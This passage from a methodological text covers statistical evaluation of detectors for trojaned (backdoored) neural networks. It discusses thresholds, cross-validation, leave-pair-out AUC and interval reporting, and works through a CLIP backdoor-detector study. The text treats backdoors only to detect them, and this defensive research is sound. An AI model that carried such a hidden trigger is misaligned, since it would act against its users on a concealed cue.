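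A threshold fixed in advance leaves every network for testing, so both measured rates are unbiased for that threshold. If it is the best threshold, the expected accuracy is 2.8 standard errors above chance, as calculated earlier. The threshold doesn't need to be exactly right, since an error of half a standard deviation lowers the expected accuracy from 82% to 79%, but an error of a full standard deviation lowers it to 72%.

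It is hard to choose a fixed threshold that will work on new networks. One of Lelle's two thresholds also worked on other base models, but the other failed when the rank of the adapters changed. The researcher can at least discover such a failure, because she tests the threshold on networks she did not use to choose it.

"In advance" means before anyone saw the scores of the test networks. A round number that the researcher chose after looking at the ROC curve is a data-driven threshold, even if it also appears in older papers. A dated plan or an earlier publication makes it easy to check that the researcher chose the threshold in advance.

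### Detectors that are themselves trained

The advice to calculate the area on every network applies only to a detector with a fixed formula. If a detector learns from labelled networks, its area must be measured on networks it did not learn from.

Huster and Ekwedike (2021), in *TOP*, describe both kinds. For one picture, they looked for the change within a set size limit that moved an image classifier furthest from its original answer, then added the same change to other pictures. In a trojaned network, such a change often fools the network on many pictures because it resembles the trigger. The *fool rate* is the share of cases in which the predicted class changes.

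Calculating the fool rate doesn't require labelled networks. On ten small classifiers of clothing pictures, it was 0.08 for both clean networks and between 0.30 and 0.81 for the eight trojaned ones, so the area was 1. No network had to be set aside. This is only modest evidence, since a useless score would have a 1 in 45 chance of ranking the two clean networks lowest.

Huster and Ekwedike's full detector, by contrast, measures the fool rate and a related quantity for many types and sizes of change, then combines them with logistic regression, which turns several measurements into one probability. They drop any measurement with a negative weight and refit until all weights are positive, because every measurement should rise when a network is trojaned. They found that this helped most with small training sets. For the TrojAI benchmark, they had separate networks for training and testing, with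 1,000 and 100 respectively in the first round.

With few networks, it is essential to evaluate the detector on networks that were not used to train it. Suppose someone gives each of twelve networks eleven random numbers. For almost any such numbers, unrestricted logistic regression can separate the networks perfectly, whichever six are labeled "trojaned". The area on the training networks would be 1, although the numbers contain no information about the labels.

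*Cross-validation* avoids sacrificing a fixed part of the networks. The researcher divides them into groups called folds, trains the detector on all folds but one, scores the networks in the remaining fold, and repeats this for each fold. Every network then has a score from a detector that never saw its label. She can turn these scores into an area in two ways:

- *Pooled area.* She puts all the scores together and counts pairs as usual.
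- *Averaged area.* She calculates an area within each fold and takes the mean.

Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, warn that pooling compares scores from different trained detectors, and those scores may be on different scales. Averaging the areas from each fold avoids those comparisons but uses fewer pairs. With ten networks of each kind and five folds, each fold has two networks of each kind, which make four pairs, so the averaged area uses 20 of the 100 pairs.

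Pooling can give a very misleading area when each fold is a single network. For example, a detector could ignore the network it is scoring and return the share of trojaned networks in its training set. With ten networks of each kind, leaving out a trojaned network gives a score of 9/19, and leaving out a clean one gives 10/19. Every clean network then scores higher than every trojaned one, so the pooled area is 0 even though the detector uses no information about the network. Real detectors show a weaker version of this bias when their scores depend on the class mix of their training data.

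*Leave-pair-out cross-validation* solves both problems. For every pair of one trojaned and one clean network, the researcher trains a detector on the remaining networks, scores both networks in the pair with that same detector and records whether they are in the right order. In the example, both networks in every pair score 9/18, so every pair is a tie and the area is 0.5, as it should be. *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques for estimating the area under the ROC curve* (Airola, Pahikkala and colleagues, 2011) compared these methods in a large simulation and found leave-pair-out almost unbiased, with a variance as low as that of the best alternatives.

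Ten networks of each kind require 100 training runs of the detector. This is usually affordable, because the expensive networks themselves stay the same and only the small classifier changes. Three precautions matter:

- Every step that uses labels, including the choice of measurements, has to happen again inside each training run.
- If several networks come from one base model, the researcher should leave out the relatives of the pair as well. Otherwise the detector may recognise the base model.
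- The usual interval formulas assume one fixed detector, and here there are 100 slightly different ones. To test for any signal at all, she can shuffle the labels many times and repeat the whole procedure each time.

### A preset threshold on fifty models

Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, tested a whole-network detector with a threshold that they describe as pre-registered. The detector examines versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, adapted to a particular set of classes. For each of ten picture datasets, they trained one clean model and four trojaned ones, each with a different attack, for a total of 10 clean and 40 trojaned models.

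For each of 50 candidate classes, the detector searches for one faint change to 1,000 unrelated pictures that would make the model assign them to that class. A class gets a high score if the search is easy and the change works on most pictures. The detector then standardises the 50 class scores within the model. The highest standardised score is the model's score, and the detector flags the model if that score is at least 2. The detector uses no other models, so it needs no calibration networks.

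The detector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly. It flagged one clean model and missed two trojaned ones. The table gives exact binomial intervals for the two rates and Newcombe's interval for the area. All three methods assume the models are independent.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.973 | 0.83 to 0.996 |
| TPR | 38/40 = 95% | 83% to 99% |
| FPR | 1/10 = 10% | 0.3% to 45% |

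The 94% accuracy should be compared with the 80% that a detector would get by flagging all 50 models. With equal numbers of clean and trojaned models, the same true and false positive rates would give an accuracy of 92.5%. The method detects 95% of trojaned models (the TPR), not the 94% that Jindal and colleagues report in their conclusion, which is the accuracy over all 50 models.

The area is good evidence that the detector works. It means about 389 of the 400 pairs are in the right order, and Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.02. Even the lower limit of Newcombe's interval, 0.83, is far above chance.

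The area also allows a fair comparison with two older methods, which the researchers adapted to the same models, because it doesn't depend on whether a cutoff of 2 suits all three methods. Neural Cleanse had an area of 0.495. Pixel Backdoor had an area of 0.687, with a standard error of about 0.09. The gap between 0.973 and 0.687 is about three standard errors, even without the gain in precision from testing both methods on the same models.

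The FPR is much less certain, and the 40 trojaned models can't narrow it down, however good the TPR. If an auditing service applied the detector to 1,000 clean models of this kind, the interval would allow anywhere from about 3 to about 450 false alarms. The researchers' claim that the detector is ready for checking models before deployment depends on where in that range the true rate lies.

Splitting the models would have made the false-alarm rate even more uncertain. Jindal and colleagues suggest that a user with a few labelled models should replace the preset threshold with the one that maximises Youden's index. If they had done this with half of their own models, they would have had five clean models left for testing. One false alarm among those five would give an interval of 0.5% to 72% for the false-alarm rate.

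The preset threshold of 2 was therefore a good choice for this test, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. The researchers justify it partly by saying that their results look stable at thresholds above 2, but those results come from the test models themselves. A model's score is also the highest of its class scores, so it tends to rise with the number of candidate classes. If the class scores in a clean model were normally distributed, the highest of 50 would reach 2 about two-thirds of the time, and the highest of ten about a fifth of the time. Only one of the ten clean models reached 2, so the class scores evidently have a different distribution. But other clean models may not behave the same way, and the researchers advise keeping a calibrated threshold only for runs with the same number of classes.

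The models aren't fully independent either. All 50 come from the same version of CLIP, and the five models for each dataset share their training pictures. All three errors occurred on datasets where the adapted model separated the classes poorly. A simple check would be to compare each trojaned model only with the clean one from its own dataset, which gives 40 pairs.

Model-level results can hide errors about the target class. The counts of correctly identified target classes imply that one of the 38 flagged trojaned models had a high score for the wrong class. The detector correctly flagged that model, but an investigator following up would have looked for the wrong attack.

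### Which result to report

With few networks, the area should be the main result when the question is whether a detector's score contains any information about trojans, or which of two detectors ranks networks better. Neither question involves a threshold, so there is no reason to set networks aside to choose one. A researcher with ten trojaned and ten clean networks is nearly always asking one of these two questions.

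If a researcher claims that someone could use the detector to accept or reject networks, she needs to report a result at a threshold. A high area can't support that claim because it measures only how well the detector ranks networks, and a user with a single network has nothing to rank it against. She also has to explain how she chose the threshold and test it on networks she didn't use to choose it. If she has too few networks for that test, she should report the area instead and limit her claim to ranking.

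She should also report the TPR and FPR whenever she fixed a threshold beforehand. They take no extra work, and they test whether the scores fall in the expected range, which the area does not measure. She should report the area with them because it helps to interpret a failed threshold. If the area is high, the detector may only need recalibrating, but if it is low, a new threshold usually won't help much.

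The other good reason to report a threshold is having many clean networks. Public model collections, or fine-tuning that takes little compute, may supply a hundred of them even when trojaned networks are scarce. The researcher can then set the threshold on some of the clean networks, measure the FPR on the rest, and use every trojaned network to measure the TPR. This works only if she has good reason to believe her clean networks are clean and they resemble the networks that users will screen.

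Splitting both classes in half makes sense when each half is large enough to be a study on its own. With 100 networks of each kind, the held-out half has 100 networks in total, and an accuracy of 82% measured on it has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The margin is 17 points with 20 networks of each kind and 24 points with ten.

She should choose a measure before seeing the results. Otherwise she can report whichever of the area and the accuracy looks better, which is another way of picking the best of several numbers. If she wants to show the best threshold on her test networks, she can present it as a description of the data, next to the accuracy a useless detector would reach by the same search.

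The report should give the numbers of clean and trojaned networks separately, because the total is a poor guide to precision. It should also state how many base models and training recipes the networks came from. If it reports the area, it should include an interval that still works when the classes separate perfectly. If it reports a threshold result, it should include the counts behind both rates, such as 1 of 10, because "10%" could also mean 100 of 1,000.

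A study should also publish a table with one row per network, giving its score, label, base model and training recipe. Readers can then check whether one network is responsible for the result, or pool the scores with those from a later study that used the same detector and kind of network.
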